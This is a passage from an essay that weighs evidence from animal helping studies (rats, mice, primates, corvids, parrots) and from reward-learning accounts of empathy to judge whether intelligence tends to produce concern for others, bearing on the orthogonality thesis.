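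In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) removed the reward of playing together by releasing the trapped rat into a space behind a clear, perforated divider. Over 12 daily sessions, five of eight rats regularly freed a cagemate and four of eight freed a stranger of another strain. None of the eight rats that faced an empty tube learned to open it. In a second experiment, 31 of 56 rats (55%) became regular openers, compared with roughly 70% in the original version, which suggests that rats open the door partly, but not only, for company.

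Ruzal and colleagues also suppressed activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, while rats took the original version of the test. The rats kept opening the door, but when activity was suppressed during the early sessions, they spent less time in friendly contact with the companion they had freed. This supports the idea that wanting company and wanting to open the door depend on partly different processes.

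The rats may still have been relieving their own distress. The empty-tube control cannot rule this out, because opening an empty tube would not relieve that distress, and Ruzal and colleagues accept that such motives are hard to separate. The original test was already a good example of helping. The new one makes the simplest selfish explanation less plausible, but it does not show that the rats wanted the other rat's welfare for its own sake.

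The evidence from mice is more striking but harder to interpret. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that mice placed with anaesthetised cagemates gripped the unconscious animal's tongue in their teeth and pulled it repeatedly. Mice treated this way regained their footing sooner than mice left alone. When the researchers pinched the tongue, paw or back of anaesthetised mice, only pinching the tongue shortened recovery. *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tongue-pulling, which also helped open the airway and stopped when the other mouse began to move.

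Some neuroscientists doubt that this is rescue. In *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation*, Peggy Mason told Scientific American that the mice were disturbed by their unresponsive companions but were investigating them out of curiosity. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, notes that the unconscious and dead mice in the experiment by Sun and colleagues lay on their backs, while the "sleeping" mice used for comparison lay on their bellies. Mice rarely lie on their backs, so the odd posture and exposed mouth may have set off ordinary grooming.

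The results of the two experiments also differ in important details. Sun and colleagues saw the behaviour towards dead mice, and Cao and colleagues did not. Cao and colleagues found that females did it less to strangers than to cagemates, while males did it equally to both. According to Scientific American, Sun and colleagues found that mice generally favoured familiar partners and that the mice that sometimes did it to strangers were female. The behaviour clearly benefits the unconscious mouse, but by the standard of Kopp and colleagues, the intention to help remains unproven.

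### Are dogs and crows alike?

Newen and colleagues (2026) try to compare species that have never taken the same test by giving each group of animals a profile instead of a verdict on whether it has empathy. The profile has five dimensions: registering another's emotion, registering its situation, taking its perspective, behaving flexibly and coordinating with others. Each dimension contains four or five abilities, scored 0 if absent, 2 if weakly present and 4 if strongly present, and the dimension's score is their average. Rats, for example, score 2, 4, 2 and 0 on the four abilities related to emotion, which gives an average of 2.

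Averaging the scores that Newen and colleagues assign gives the following profiles:

| Dimension | Rats and mice | Great apes | Dogs and wolves | Corvids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another's emotion | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Another's situation | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Another's perspective | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Flexibility | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Social coordination | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

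Newen and colleagues point out that corvids and canids (here dogs and wolves) have fairly similar profiles, even though birds and mammals separated early, face different problems and have differently organised brains. They attribute the similarity to convergent evolution, especially since both families include social species, and predict that corvids and canids will also show similar empathetic behaviour.

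The profiles are a sensible way to organise scattered evidence, but they do not show that empathy evolved separately in dogs and crows. That would require evidence that the common ancestor of birds and mammals lacked empathy. Newen and colleagues compared four living groups and did not reconstruct any ancestor, so they proposed convergence to explain the similarity but did not test it. They predict similar behaviour and support this with examples such as consolation in both dogs and ravens.

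The similarity is also less special than it first appears. The gaps in the table add up to 2.5 points between corvids and dogs and wolves, but only 1.3 between corvids and great apes. Corvids have the same average for social coordination as dogs and wolves, but dogs and wolves score high on helping and low on consolation, while corvids do the reverse.

The scoring method makes some of these numbers unreliable. Each group receives the best score that any of its species has convincingly earned, so the corvid profile may combine a crow's skill with tools and a raven's consolation even if no single species does both. The method also makes a group's score more vulnerable to false positives. If four species indifferent to others each had a 5% chance of producing one, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one did, which would raise the whole group's score. Some zeros mean only that nobody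 has reported any findings.

A more serious problem for the argument about intelligence is that the profile partly measures intelligence. Flexibility includes tool use, self-control and solving new problems, so a clever species scores higher on empathy because it is clever. Newen and colleagues included flexibility to exclude rigid, inborn helping like that of ants, but using these scores to show that intelligence and empathy go together would be circular. Newen and colleagues also left out the attitude of caring for another, which the argument against the orthogonality thesis needs to find. They replaced it with flexibility and social coordination because it is largely inaccessible in animals that cannot talk.

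### Counting origins

Suppose someone accepts every positive result and draws up a list of ten prosocial species:

- Primates: chimpanzee, bonobo, orangutan, long-tailed macaque and common marmoset.
- Canids: dog and wolf.
- Corvids: raven, jackdaw and azure-winged magpie.

The ten species are not ten separate pieces of evidence, because related species may have inherited the trait from a common ancestor. If it evolved separately in the ancestors of the primates, the canids and the birds, there are three origins. If the common ancestor of primates and canids already had it, the seven mammals share one origin and the birds have another. If the common ancestor of mammals and birds had it, there is only one origin.

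The number of separate origins depends on the trait. Sensitivity to a companion's distress is widespread among mammals, so it is probably old. Ruzal and colleagues describe the brain network active in helping rats as strikingly similar to the one involved in human empathy. The hormone oxytocin affects social behaviour in many mammals. Massen and colleagues suggest that all primates may have inherited a basic tendency to help.

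Traits that rely on a shared mechanism can still have separate origins. Birds and bats separately evolved wings from the same ancestral forelimb. Similarly, apes and dogs might have inherited sensitivity to distress from an early mammal and later evolved more elaborate kinds of helping independently.

Feeding others without being asked is a better candidate for separate origins. Marmosets and azure-winged magpies have done it in similar tests, while several of their relatives have not. If their common ancestor had the habit, many lineages must have lost it since, so two separate gains are a simpler explanation. But both species are cooperative breeders, so their similarity does little to show that intelligence is the cause.

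Defining the trait very broadly raises the count of separate origins. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* lists cooperation in ants, cleaner fish, ravens, wolves and elephants, and infers that helping and cooperation evolved convergently. Cooperation has surely evolved many times, but the paper defines it as action that benefits both parties, which requires neither concern for the other nor much intelligence.

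The order of events matters as much as the number of origins. If early mammals were already sensitive to one another's distress, the trait is older than the intelligence of apes and dogs, and their intelligence cannot have produced it. At most, it could have extended the trait, for example by helping an animal work out what a companion needs. To settle how old the trait is in birds and mammals, researchers would need to test animals on the branches between them, such as lizards, turtles and crocodiles, which would be much more informative than another study of dogs.

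### Which animals researchers test

The species studied are far from a random sample. In *Do goats exhibit prosocial motivation?*, Pahl, Rault and colleagues (2025) say that research has concentrated on a few species and a few kinds of experiment. They built a device that let one goat lower a food dispenser to the others by stepping onto a platform, though it could not eat from the dispenser itself. Ten of the 12 goats learned to operate the device, and they used it more when it supplied food than when it did not. If goats do this, other unremarkable animals may too, and the usual list of intelligent animals that help others may partly reflect which species researchers have chosen to study.

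Researchers also have good practical reasons to choose social species, which tolerate a partner in the next cage and have relationships worth studying. As a result, nearly every positive case comes from animals that live in groups, whatever causes them to help.

Selective publication could distort the picture further. Suppose researchers tested 40 indifferent species, with a 5% chance of a false positive in each. They would expect two positive results, and if they published only those, readers would learn only of two species that appear kind. Real journals are not that selective, as the published failures of ravens and bonobos show, but researchers can always blame a negative result on the animal misunderstanding the apparatus, which makes the result easier to leave unpublished.

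Orangutans are a useful exception to the usual choice of species because they are highly intelligent and fairly solitary. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* reports that in one comparison of apes that included bonobos, only the orangutans handed tools to partners in distress.

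## Testing intelligence against kinship, parental care and group living

Natural selection can favour helping for reasons unrelated to intelligence, mainly kinship, returned favours, parental care and dependence on a partner or group. If these explain which animals help one another, the argument from animals fails at its second premise, that intelligence produced the concern. Biologists can state several of these conditions exactly. Since 2014 they have also given the same test to 15 primate species, eight corvid species and four parrot species to see which conditions are associated with generosity.

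### Kinship and returned favours

A gene can spread by making an animal help its relatives, because relatives often carry copies of the same gene. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when this pays. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a helpful act if

*rB* > *C*

Here *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, *r*, is the probability, above the population average, that the two animals share a gene by descent.

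For full siblings, *r* is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. There is a half chance that an animal got the gene from the parent through whom the cousins are related, a half chance that this parent's sibling has it too, and a half chance that the sibling passed it on to the cousin.

Suppose that sharing food reduces an animal's own offspring by 0.3 on average and allows the recipient to raise one more. If the recipient is a full sibling, *rB* is 0.5, which is more than 0.3, so selection favours sharing. If the recipient is a cousin, *rB* is only 0.125, so selection works against sharing unless the cousin gains more than 2.4 offspring. If the recipient is unrelated, *r* is zero, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favour sharing.

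Where nestmates are usually relatives, an animal that helps anyone who smells of the nest will mostly help relatives, without doing any of this arithmetic. The ants that dug out buried nestmates but ignored ants from other colonies may have been following such a rule.

Returned favours can make it worthwhile to help an animal that is not a relative. Suppose two animals help each other each time they meet, and each pays a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. After each meeting, the chance that they will meet again is *w*, so they meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average. If both keep helping, each gains (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A cheat that accepts help and gives none gains *b* once, after which its partner stops helping. Helping pays better than cheating if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to

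*wb* > *c*

Suppose an animal loses 1 by helping, its partner gains 3, and the chance of meeting again is 0.5. Then *wb* is 1.5, more than the 1 lost, so helping is the better strategy. Two animals that help each other meet twice on average and gain 4 each, while a cheat would gain 3. If the chance of meeting again is only 0.2, *wb* falls to 0.6 and the cheat does better.

Reciprocity is harder for an animal than helping kin, since it has to recognise its partner and stop helping one that cheats. Vampire bats seem able to do this, as they favour companions that recently fed them. Among primates, reciprocity may depend more on feeling than on keeping track of favours. In *Social interdependencies*, van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart reanalysed a review of earlier studies and found that primates returned favours in about 73% of the studies that involved grooming, but in only 38% of the experiments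 that used tokens. They suggest that the touch involved in grooming puts an animal in the mood to help. But there were few studies, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

### Parental care and dependence on a partner

Parents need a strong urge to look after their young, and in many species the urge has to last while the young are out of sight. A bird that forgot its chicks whenever it left the nest would soon lose them. Van Schaik and colleagues propose that concern for others began with parental care and that the same mechanism later extended to other relationships, first with relatives, then with mates and unrelated friends, and sometimes with a whole group.

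They support this with similarities between parenting and friendship. Separation distresses bonded partners much as it distresses parents and infants. Oxytocin, a hormone that helps regulate parental care, also rises in wild chimpanzees when they groom a close companion, but not when they groom another group member. These similarities are good evidence that the two kinds of relationship share biological mechanisms, but weaker evidence about which came first. Parental care is the more plausible starting point because it is useful even to animals that otherwise live alone.

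Animals can end up caring for another's young because the triggers for care are often crude. The biologist Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, describes the reed warbler, a small bird whose nests cuckoos lay eggs in. The warbler can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own by very subtle differences, yet it accepts a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own. Crude triggers can still be useful. In a species whose grown offspring stay at home, a young adult that responds to any begging infant will usually be feeding its own brothers and sisters, and Hamilton's rule favours such help.

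An animal that depends on a partner can also benefit from helping it, even if the partner is unrelated and never returns the favour. Suppose a pair of birds can raise four chicks together, but either bird alone could raise only one. A bird whose mate dies then loses three chicks. If giving the mate some food lowers its risk of death by ten percentage points, the giver gains 0.3 chicks on average, and selection favours giving the food if doing so reduces the giver's expected number of chicks by less than that. Biologists call this stake in each other's survival interdependence. An animal that cheated its partner too badly would harm itself.

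None of these conditions requires much intelligence. Dornhaus points out that some microbes and insects are highly altruistic, while some fairly intelligent animals are solitary. She adds that intelligence helps an organism reach its goals without determining what they are, which is close to Bostrom's view. Helping can evolve without intelligence, but that does not prove it did so in apes or crows. To find out, researchers have to compare species that differ in both intelligence and way of life.

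### Fifteen primate species

Cooperative breeders, such as azure-winged magpies, combine several of these conditions. The animals that help the parents are often relatives, they have to notice what infants need, and the parents depend on them. According to the cooperative breeding hypothesis, this way of life produces a general readiness to help. If intelligence were the cause instead, the most intelligent species should be the most generous.

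Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested these and other explanations on 24 groups of primates from 15 species, including lemurs, monkeys, apes and human children. In their group service test, an animal could feed the others by pulling a handle and holding it while another took the food. If the first animal let go, the board carrying the food slid away. Each species' score was the percentage of trials in which the group received food during the last two of five test sessions, when the animals had already had plenty of time to learn that pulling brought them nothing. Only animals that pulled significantly more often when there was food on the board counted towards the score.

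The researchers then tested how well each of eight features of a species predicted its score, using statistics that account for related species tending to be alike. They compared the predictions using AICc, a measure that is lower when a model fits the data more closely and higher when it is more complex. The table shows how far each feature's AICc is above that of the best feature, so lower is better. A gap of more than about ten usually means that the weaker explanation has almost no support.

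| Feature of the species | Gap without humans | Gap with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Care of infants by non-mothers | 0 | 0 |
| Bonds between mates | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance (how evenly a group shares access to food) | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that split and rejoin (a stand-in for self-control) | 23.8 | 29.4 |

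Care by non-mothers was easily the best predictor. Brain size, the proxy for intelligence, was a poor one. When brain size was considered alone and the human data were left out, species with larger brains gave slightly less, the opposite of what the argument from animals would lead us to expect. This weak effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for care by non-mothers.

The human participants were three groups of kindergarten children aged four to seven, tested without their teachers so that they would not give just to please an adult. They gave about as much as the other primates' results would predict for a species with our amount of shared child care. Humans have by far the largest brains in the sample, but the children's generosity in this test needed no explanation beyond shared child care.

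Burkart and colleagues also checked who fed whom. If bonds between mates made animals generous, mates should have fed each other most. In common marmosets, breeding pairs fed each other less often than chance would predict. Lion tamarins did favour their mates, but when the researchers removed the breeding female for a session, the rest of the group still delivered food in 90% of trials, compared with 98.6% in the session before.

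This is the most direct evidence against the idea that intelligence makes primates generous, but the test measured only unsolicited giving. The researchers accept that other great apes may help in response to signs of need, which could depend more on intelligence. Brain size is also a rough measure of intelligence, and for most species, including chimpanzees, the study tested only one group.

### The problem of one family

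Nearly all the cooperative breeders in the primate sample are callitrichids, the family of small Central and South American monkeys made up of marmosets and tamarins. Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, note that callitrichids are the only primates apart from humans that breed this way. They also have relatively small brains and produce young faster than any other primates. Any of these shared traits, or something nobody measured, might explain why they are generous. Statistical methods can account for the relationship between marmosets and tamarins, but the family still provides only one independent origin of cooperative breeding.

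The same problem affects the result for brain size. If a single small-brained family is generous for some other reason, larger brains will appear to go with less giving across the whole sample. The result therefore supports the conclusion that primates with small brains can be very generous, but not that intelligence makes primates selfish.

Thornton and colleagues also doubt that the experiments reflect natural behaviour. In the wild, they report, adult callitrichids give food almost entirely to young animals, often after begging and some resistance. Food passes between adults mostly when the dominant female steals it. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* reports more generosity in captive marmosets, which may share up to 80% of the food they obtain in some tests. Adults sometimes call the young and hold out food until they come. In both accounts the natural recipients are mostly infants,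 which fits the idea that generosity towards adults is parental behaviour that has spread beyond infants, though the spread may be slight outside the laboratory.

Another objection is that the best predictor, "care by non-mothers", includes care by fathers, which is common in species that do not breed cooperatively. The primate data may therefore show the effect of fathers as well as helpers. This matters for the cooperative breeding hypothesis but much less for the argument about intelligence, because both explanations attribute generosity to the care of young.

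Differences within the callitrichid family provide a little more evidence. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, studied 49 common marmosets, a species in which males do more of the helping. Groups with more female helpers were less generous. Males became more generous with age or experience of rearing young, while females did not. Taxonomic family cannot explain these differences, since all the animals were marmosets, but the differences fit the idea that generosity follows from an animal's role in caring for young.

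### Corvids and parrots

Birds provide a better test because cooperative breeding evolved in them separately from primates, and about 40% of corvid species do it. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, gave the group service test to 72 birds from eight species, including two cooperative breeders, the azure-winged magpie and the carrion crow. They also compared colonial species with territorial ones, because colonial birds must tolerate close neighbours. Under the self-domestication hypothesis, selection against aggression makes animals more tolerant, and generosity follows as a side effect.

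In *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025) used the same apparatus with four species of parrot. Only the eclectus breeds cooperatively, with several males bringing food to each of several females while the females sit on their eggs.

The table gives the percentage of food that each group delivered in the last two test sessions. The corvid figures count only birds that landed on the perch significantly more often in the test than in both control conditions, which is why one group of magpies scores lower here than in the 2016 experiment. The parrot figures count every bird, so it is safer to compare species within each family.

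| Species | Cooperative breeder? | Nesting | Food delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Colony | 98% and 64% |
| Carrion crow | Yes | Territory | 57% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | Territory | 70% and 0% |
| Jackdaw | No | Colony | 33% |
| Raven | No | Territory | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | Territory | 16% |
| Rook | No | Colony | 2% |
| Siberian jay | No | Territory | 0% and 0% |
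| Eclectus parrot | Yes | Territory | 98% |
| Blue-headed macaw | No | Territory | 94% |
| Galah (a cockatoo) | No | Colony | 78% |
| African grey parrot | No | Territory | 25% |

All three cooperatively breeding species delivered more than half the food. Among the other species, the share delivered ranged from none to almost all. Cooperative breeding therefore seems to favour giving but not to be necessary for it.

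The statistical support from the corvids is real but fragile. Females from cooperatively breeding species landed on the perch more often than other females, and males from colonial species landed more often than other males. When the researchers repeated the analysis eight times, leaving out one species each time, the male result held every time but the female result held only twice. The female result is also hard to reconcile with behaviour in the wild, because most helpers in several of these species are male.

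Other features of the experiment may have affected individual scores. Only three of the 12 rooks got used to the apparatus. The Siberian jays were the only birds tested in the wild. In the generous group of New Caledonian crows, one juvenile delivered almost all the food, and the other group had only two birds.

The parrot results are weaker still as a test of cooperative breeding. The eclectus parrots landed more often than the other species, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. There were only five eclectus parrots, all in one group, so the study cannot separate the effect of their breeding system from anything else about those birds. Two of them had learned to step on the perch repeatedly during control sessions, which brought on the next trial in which they could feed themselves. Without these two, the group's deliveries over all sessions fall from 99%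 to 49%.

There are some signs that the eclectus parrots' giving was different in kind, since they always landed before another bird had arrived to take the food, whereas the macaws did so in only 9% of their deliveries. But the galahs, which do not breed cooperatively, also usually landed first. Parrots that nest territorially landed more often than those that nest in colonies, the opposite of the pattern in corvids. Parrots in more tolerant groups also landed more often. Brucks and colleagues consider interdependence a possible explanation for the generosity of the macaws, which live in small groups and may rely heavily on one another.

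The parrots gave more to birds they were friendly with, and more to unrelated birds than to relatives. Hamilton's rule concerns the conditions under which helping evolves, so this result does not contradict it. An urge to help that evolved among relatives may now respond to familiarity or friendship. Captive groups also offer a limited choice of partners, so the preference for unrelated birds may not hold elsewhere.

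These studies partly answer the objection about the marmoset family. Shared care also goes with giving in a second, distantly related group of animals, including two kinds of corvid from different genera. Ravens, which are closely related to carrion crows but do not breed cooperatively, gave much less. But three cooperative breeders, most represented by one small group, are too few to establish a general law.

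Neither bird study used brain size as a predictor, so they test intelligence less directly than the primate study does, but they still make intelligence an unlikely explanation for the differences among corvids. Horn and colleagues see no reason to think that the less generous species are less intelligent, and ravens are among the cleverest birds. If intelligence were enough to make corvids generous, their scores should not range from 0% to 98%.

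The result also depends on the task. In an earlier experiment with tokens, African greys helped their partners and blue-headed macaws did not, the reverse of what happened here. A single test is therefore a poor guide to how much a species generally cares about others.

### Could group living produce both?

Even if intelligent species were kinder on average, intelligence need not be the reason. Group living could favour both traits. An animal in a group has to keep track of rivals and allies, which may favour intelligence, and it depends on its companions, which may favour concern for them. The two traits would then occur together because of a common cause, group living, even though neither produced the other.

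Suppose that half of 100 species live in groups. Among the group-living species, 80% are clever and 80% are kind. Among the solitary species, 20% are clever and 20% are kind. Within each group, clever species are no more likely to be kind than the rest. Across all 100 species, however, 34 of the 50 clever species are kind, compared with 16 of the other 50. Clever species are therefore about twice as likely to be kind, even though intelligence has no effect on kindness in this example. The difference disappears when clever species are compared only with others that live in the same way.

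It is less certain that group living favours intelligence. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent meta-analysis which found that more social animals tend to do better on measures of cognition, although most of the studies it covered were of mammals and birds. Other comparisons cited in the paper found no link, or a negative one. Among reptiles other than birds, for example, solitary species have larger brains relative to their bodies. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) compared 1,886 bird species and found that brain size was related to social bonds and territorial behaviour, but not in the direction that the "social brain" theory predicts.

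Parental care may be a better candidate for a common cause. Large brains use a lot of energy, and a young animal cannot find enough food to grow one before it learns to feed itself. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, argue that parents solve this problem by feeding their young for longer. Birds with helpless chicks that are fed by their parents have larger brains for their size than birds whose chicks feed themselves soon after hatching. If long parental care both makes large brains possible and gives rise to concern for others, large brains and concern will tend to occur together. The study covered only brains, so the link to concern is inferred from the separate work on parenting and friendship.

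Intelligence could also be one of the causes of kindness, but only indirectly. Perhaps a lineage that benefits from intelligence evolves helpless, slow-growing young, and the need to care for them for years then produces concern. An artificial mind would not acquire concern this way merely by becoming more capable.

Cooperative breeding seems to increase giving without increasing intelligence. Thornton and colleagues point out that cooperatively breeding primates other than humans have small brains, and that cooperative breeding is not associated with larger brains in the large group of birds that includes corvids. Cooperative breeders are therefore especially useful for studying generosity separately from intelligence. If they are more generous without being more intelligent, intelligence is unlikely to be the cause.

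### Octopuses and ants

Octopuses are a contrasting case because they are intelligent but mostly solitary. Relative to body size, octopuses, squids and cuttlefish have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates. Most have short lives, many die after breeding once, and some eat their own kind. Basava and colleagues compared 79 of these species and found that those living in shallow water and on the sea floor, where food is plentiful but takes skill to get, tended to have larger brains. Their measures of social life did not predict brain size.

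Intelligence can therefore evolve without group living, as it did in octopuses, which show no obvious concern for others. But the absence of reports is weak evidence, because researchers have rarely tested octopuses for helpfulness. A defender of the argument from animals could also say that octopuses are not intelligent enough for the effect to appear, but would then have to explain why marmosets, or even rats, are intelligent enough.

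Eusocial insects, such as ants and honeybees, live in colonies where most members do not breed and instead raise the young of a few. They cooperate more closely than almost any other animals, with brains that Dornhaus puts at around 100,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Extreme cooperation therefore does not need a large brain, though insects provide little evidence about empathy, which may need a larger one.

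African mole-rats provide a similar contrast among mammals, since some species are solitary and others live in colonies much like those of ants. Van Schaik and colleagues report that the more social species have higher levels of oxytocin. According to a study that Basava and colleagues discuss, the solitary species have larger brains and more neurons. Differences in body size complicate this comparison, but it does not suggest that mole-rats became social by becoming more intelligent.

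These cases show that intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation, but they do not rule out that it makes cooperation somewhat more likely. Smoking, for example, causes many cases of lung cancer, even though some nonsmokers get the disease and many smokers do not.

### What intelligence may add

The other side's best reply is that intelligence improves concern even if it does not create it. An animal that wants its companion to eat, but cannot work out what is stopping the companion, can do little more than offer food. A cleverer animal might see that the companion needs a particular tool and pass it over. Brucks and colleagues mention an experiment in which Goffin's cockatoos gave partners the tool they needed to reach some food. Such help depends on understanding the other's problem, which the group service test hardly requires. The primate study could therefore have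 missed the kind of generosity that intelligence affects most.

Human evolution fits this reply too. In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) argue that our ancestors began to share child care first, which later helped them evolve larger brains. Once they had larger brains and language, they could plan together and cooperate on a much larger scale. Chimpanzees and bonobos are also intelligent, but they did not take up shared child care, and they give without being asked much less often than humans do. On this view, intelligence greatly extended human cooperation by building on an existing readiness to help, as in Darwin's account of conscience.

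But an animal does not always need a large brain to give help that fits another's need. Van Schaik and colleagues describe experiments in which adult marmosets kept sharing food with young animals that were not yet skilled enough to get it out of a puzzle, but stopped sharing the same food when it was easy to reach. The adults may have been following a simple rule, such as giving food to infants that fail to get any, but they still helped the young when they needed it.

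If intelligence strengthens concern that is already there, brain size should affect helping more in species that share the care of their young. The primate study by Burkart and colleagues offers a rough check, because it tested for combined effects of pairs of features, including brain size and care by non-mothers, and found none that were significant. But the study included few species and its task required little intelligence, so it could easily have missed an effect. A fairer test would compare species that share care to a similar degree but differ in intelligence, using problems in which the helper has to work out what its partner lacks.

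## Whether empathy arises as a by-product of learning

Kinship, parental care and interdependence can explain why natural selection would favour concern for others, but selection may not have had to create that concern from nothing. Perhaps any brain that learns well enough starts to respond to other minds as it responds to itself, and evolution only strengthened or restrained that response. An AI that learned in the same way might then acquire empathy without having had parents, relatives or a group. The argument from animals would then regain much of its strength, because Bostrom counts skill at prediction as part of intelligence.

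### How a selfish learner could come to care

Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) explains how empathy could arise as a by-product of learning. An animal's body supplies only a few simple signals of reward and punishment, such as the taste of food or the pain of a wound. The animal could meet far more situations than it can ever live through, so to plan, it has to estimate the reward in situations it has only imagined. Millidge argues that mammals and birds therefore learn a "reward model", which takes the brain's representation of a situation and predicts how much reward it will bring.

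The brain represents being hurt as part of its general model of the world, which is more efficient if it reuses concepts. Learning separate concepts of being hurt for oneself and for others would take at least twice as much storage and experience as learning one shared concept. The brain activity that represents "I am hurt" therefore probably overlaps with the activity that represents "you are hurt".

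The reward model has learned that being hurt is bad. When the animal sees a companion hurt, the overlap with its own injury leads the reward model to predict something bad again, and the animal wants to prevent or end it. That prediction is wrong, because the companion's injury does not hurt the animal, but it makes an animal with purely selfish rewards act as though its companion's pain mattered.

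Pleasure can spread in the same way. Suppose the reward model adds two numbers, one for chocolate being eaten and one for the eater being oneself. Both start at 0, and eating chocolate brings a reward of 1. An animal that has only experienced chocolate by eating it cannot tell which fact matters, so a standard learning rule raises both numbers equally, to 0.5. When the animal first sees a companion eating chocolate, only the first number applies, so the model predicts a reward of 0.5.

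In Millidge's account, evolution then adjusts this empathy. Oxytocin, for example, strengthens it, while other mechanisms suppress it towards rivals and outsiders. He cites a brain-imaging study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents, who at first showed an empathic response to both groups. The response to the other group then weakened, while the response to their own group grew. This order fits the idea that empathy comes first and is then restrained, but it does not show that the initial response began as a learning error.

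Any powerful learner should come to model the thoughts of others, because predicting what they will do is so useful, but this does not make it care about them. AIXI, the ideal agent in Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis, would understand people perfectly and feel nothing for them, because it can evaluate any situation exactly and has no reward model that could make mistakes. Even if Millidge is right, he has challenged only claims about which minds are likely, and an intelligent mind could still be unkind.

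The proposal predicts that animals will feel more empathy for creatures like themselves, and that nearly all mammals will feel some. Both predictions fit the evidence, but so do other explanations. Selection for helping relatives would also favour empathy for similar creatures, and all mammals could have inherited simple empathy from an early ancestor. The proposal's prediction about intelligence is less definite. Millidge suggests that more powerful models may generalise more widely and so produce broader empathy, but adds that they may also draw finer distinctions.

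### Why the mistake might not last

Steven Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that a competent learner would soon draw those finer distinctions. No adult likes feta because they like tofu, even though the two look alike and both are foods that people can pick up with a fork. Eating tofu is also easy to tell apart from watching a friend eat it, since only eating it requires you to chew and fills your stomach. The world model has to represent the two situations differently to predict what happens next, and the reward model can learn from the difference.

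In the chocolate example, the animal predicts a reward of 0.5 when its companion eats, but receives no reward. The learning rule then lowers the number for chocolate being eaten. When the animal next eats chocolate itself, the predicted total is too low, so the rule raises both numbers. After enough experience of both kinds, the number for chocolate being eaten falls to 0 and the number for the eater being oneself rises to 1. The animal still enjoys its own chocolate as much as before, but is indifferent to its companion's.

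Byrnes accepts that the mistake can happen briefly. A baby who likes hugs might enjoy seeing someone else hugged, until it learns that it gets nothing from other people's hugs. He also accepts that some overlap is permanent, because thinking about tofu probably uses some of the same brain cells no matter who is eating it. But that overlap doesn't give anyone a reason to want another person to enjoy their tofu. For concern to last, Byrnes argues, evolution must have supplied a specific mechanism, such as one that stops learning from correcting the mistake or one that makes another person's happiness rewarding in itself.

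He had already raised the chocolate example in the comments on Millidge's essay. Millidge answered that some empathy does fade, because people become desensitised to things they see often. He suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain may pass the signal to another region, which checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supplies a reward or punishment. He left open whether that check is learned or innate.

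This answer is plausible, but it removes most of the support the proposal gave to the argument from animals. If lasting concern needs an extra mechanism to turn overlap into reward, learning to predict rewards is not enough to produce it. Natural selection is the obvious candidate for the source of that mechanism in animals, so empathy would again depend on the conditions that favour helping. Greater intelligence may even weaken this accidental kind of empathy, because a better learner should discover sooner that it gets no food when another animal eats.

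### Flinching, envy and a rival's pain

Pain is a harder case for Byrnes than food. Many adults still flinch when they see someone punched in the stomach, although the punch does not hurt them. Byrnes's explanation is that a needless flinch does very little harm. Even if a movement at the edge of vision has only a 2% chance of coming just before a blow, it is worth tensing the stomach every time. The brain may therefore learn only slowly from such false alarms.

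Byrnes argues that a stray prediction error can't explain why people have submitted to torture out of empathy, because the sacrifice is too great. A commenter on Millidge's essay makes a similar point about rats that give up food to avoid shocking another rat. A learner might not correct an error that only makes it flinch, but it should notice one that changes its plans and leaves it hungry.

One could reply that this mistaken prediction is partly self-fulfilling. An animal that predicts something bad when its companion is hurt will flinch, and flinching is unpleasant. That might slow the correction of the error. However, the animal could escape the discomfort by looking away, which would not help its companion. Another commenter on Millidge's essay, for example, likes burgers but avoids thinking about how the meat is produced because that would spoil the meal.

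Feelings about rivals are a problem for any account based on overlap alone. People often feel envy when a rival eats chocolate and satisfaction when the rival gets hurt. If a person's reward model simply generalised from self to other, the first would be mildly pleasant to watch and the second unpleasant. In the discussion of Millidge's essay, Byrnes imagines that Alice steals his kettle and burns her fingers on it. The thought pleases him even if she is alone and he will never see her again, so the pleasure must come from his belief about how she feels. He represents her pain correctly but enjoys it, whereas the overlap account predicts that it would be unpleasant for him.

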